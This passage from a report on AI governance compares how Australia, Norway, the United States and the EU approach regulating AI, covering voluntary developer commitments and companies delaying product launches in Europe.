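Australia's plan would also combine the British and European approaches. The regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, AISI's partner since May, would supply technical expertise. Critics in Britain have asked for much the same arrangement. If it works, it would weaken the argument that developers stop cooperating with an institute once it becomes involved in regulation, although the Australian institute would not enforce the rules itself.

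Norway has a more direct connection to EU law. It is outside the EU but adopts most of the EU's single-market rules as a member of the European Economic Area. In 2025 its government consulted the public on a bill to apply the AI Act. This connection comes from a treaty, not from the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense. Norwegian officials could end up enforcing the EU's rules while sharing testing methods with AISI.

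### Resistance and delay

The United States, where most leading developers are based, is the main obstacle to both the British and the EU routes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position allows joint research on testing but leaves very little room for common binding rules.

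The US government has instead sought promises from the companies. In July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Leading developers later agreed to adopt internal controls, make a team responsible for them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that American consumer protection officials could punish a company that broke these public promises. If so, the commitments would be stronger than they seem, and companies could present them as an alternative to EU-style law.

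Developers can also delay products in Europe or keep them out. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after launching it in most other countries. OpenAI released its Sora video generator in the US in December 2024 and in the EU the following February. Meta's licences for Llama 4 and some earlier models granted no rights to people and companies based in the EU. These cases came before the AI Act's duties for GPAI models began, and some had more to do with privacy law, so they are weak evidence that the Act drives companies away. But they show that companies can treat Europe separately when they think its rules are too burdensome.

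The EU has also made its example harder to follow. The 2026 Omnibus left the duties of frontier developers in place but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which may be more relevant to countries with no frontier developers. South Korea's rules on high-impact AI took effect in January 2026, while the corresponding EU rules for uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027. Until then, governments will learn more about how such rules work in practice from South Korea than from the EU.
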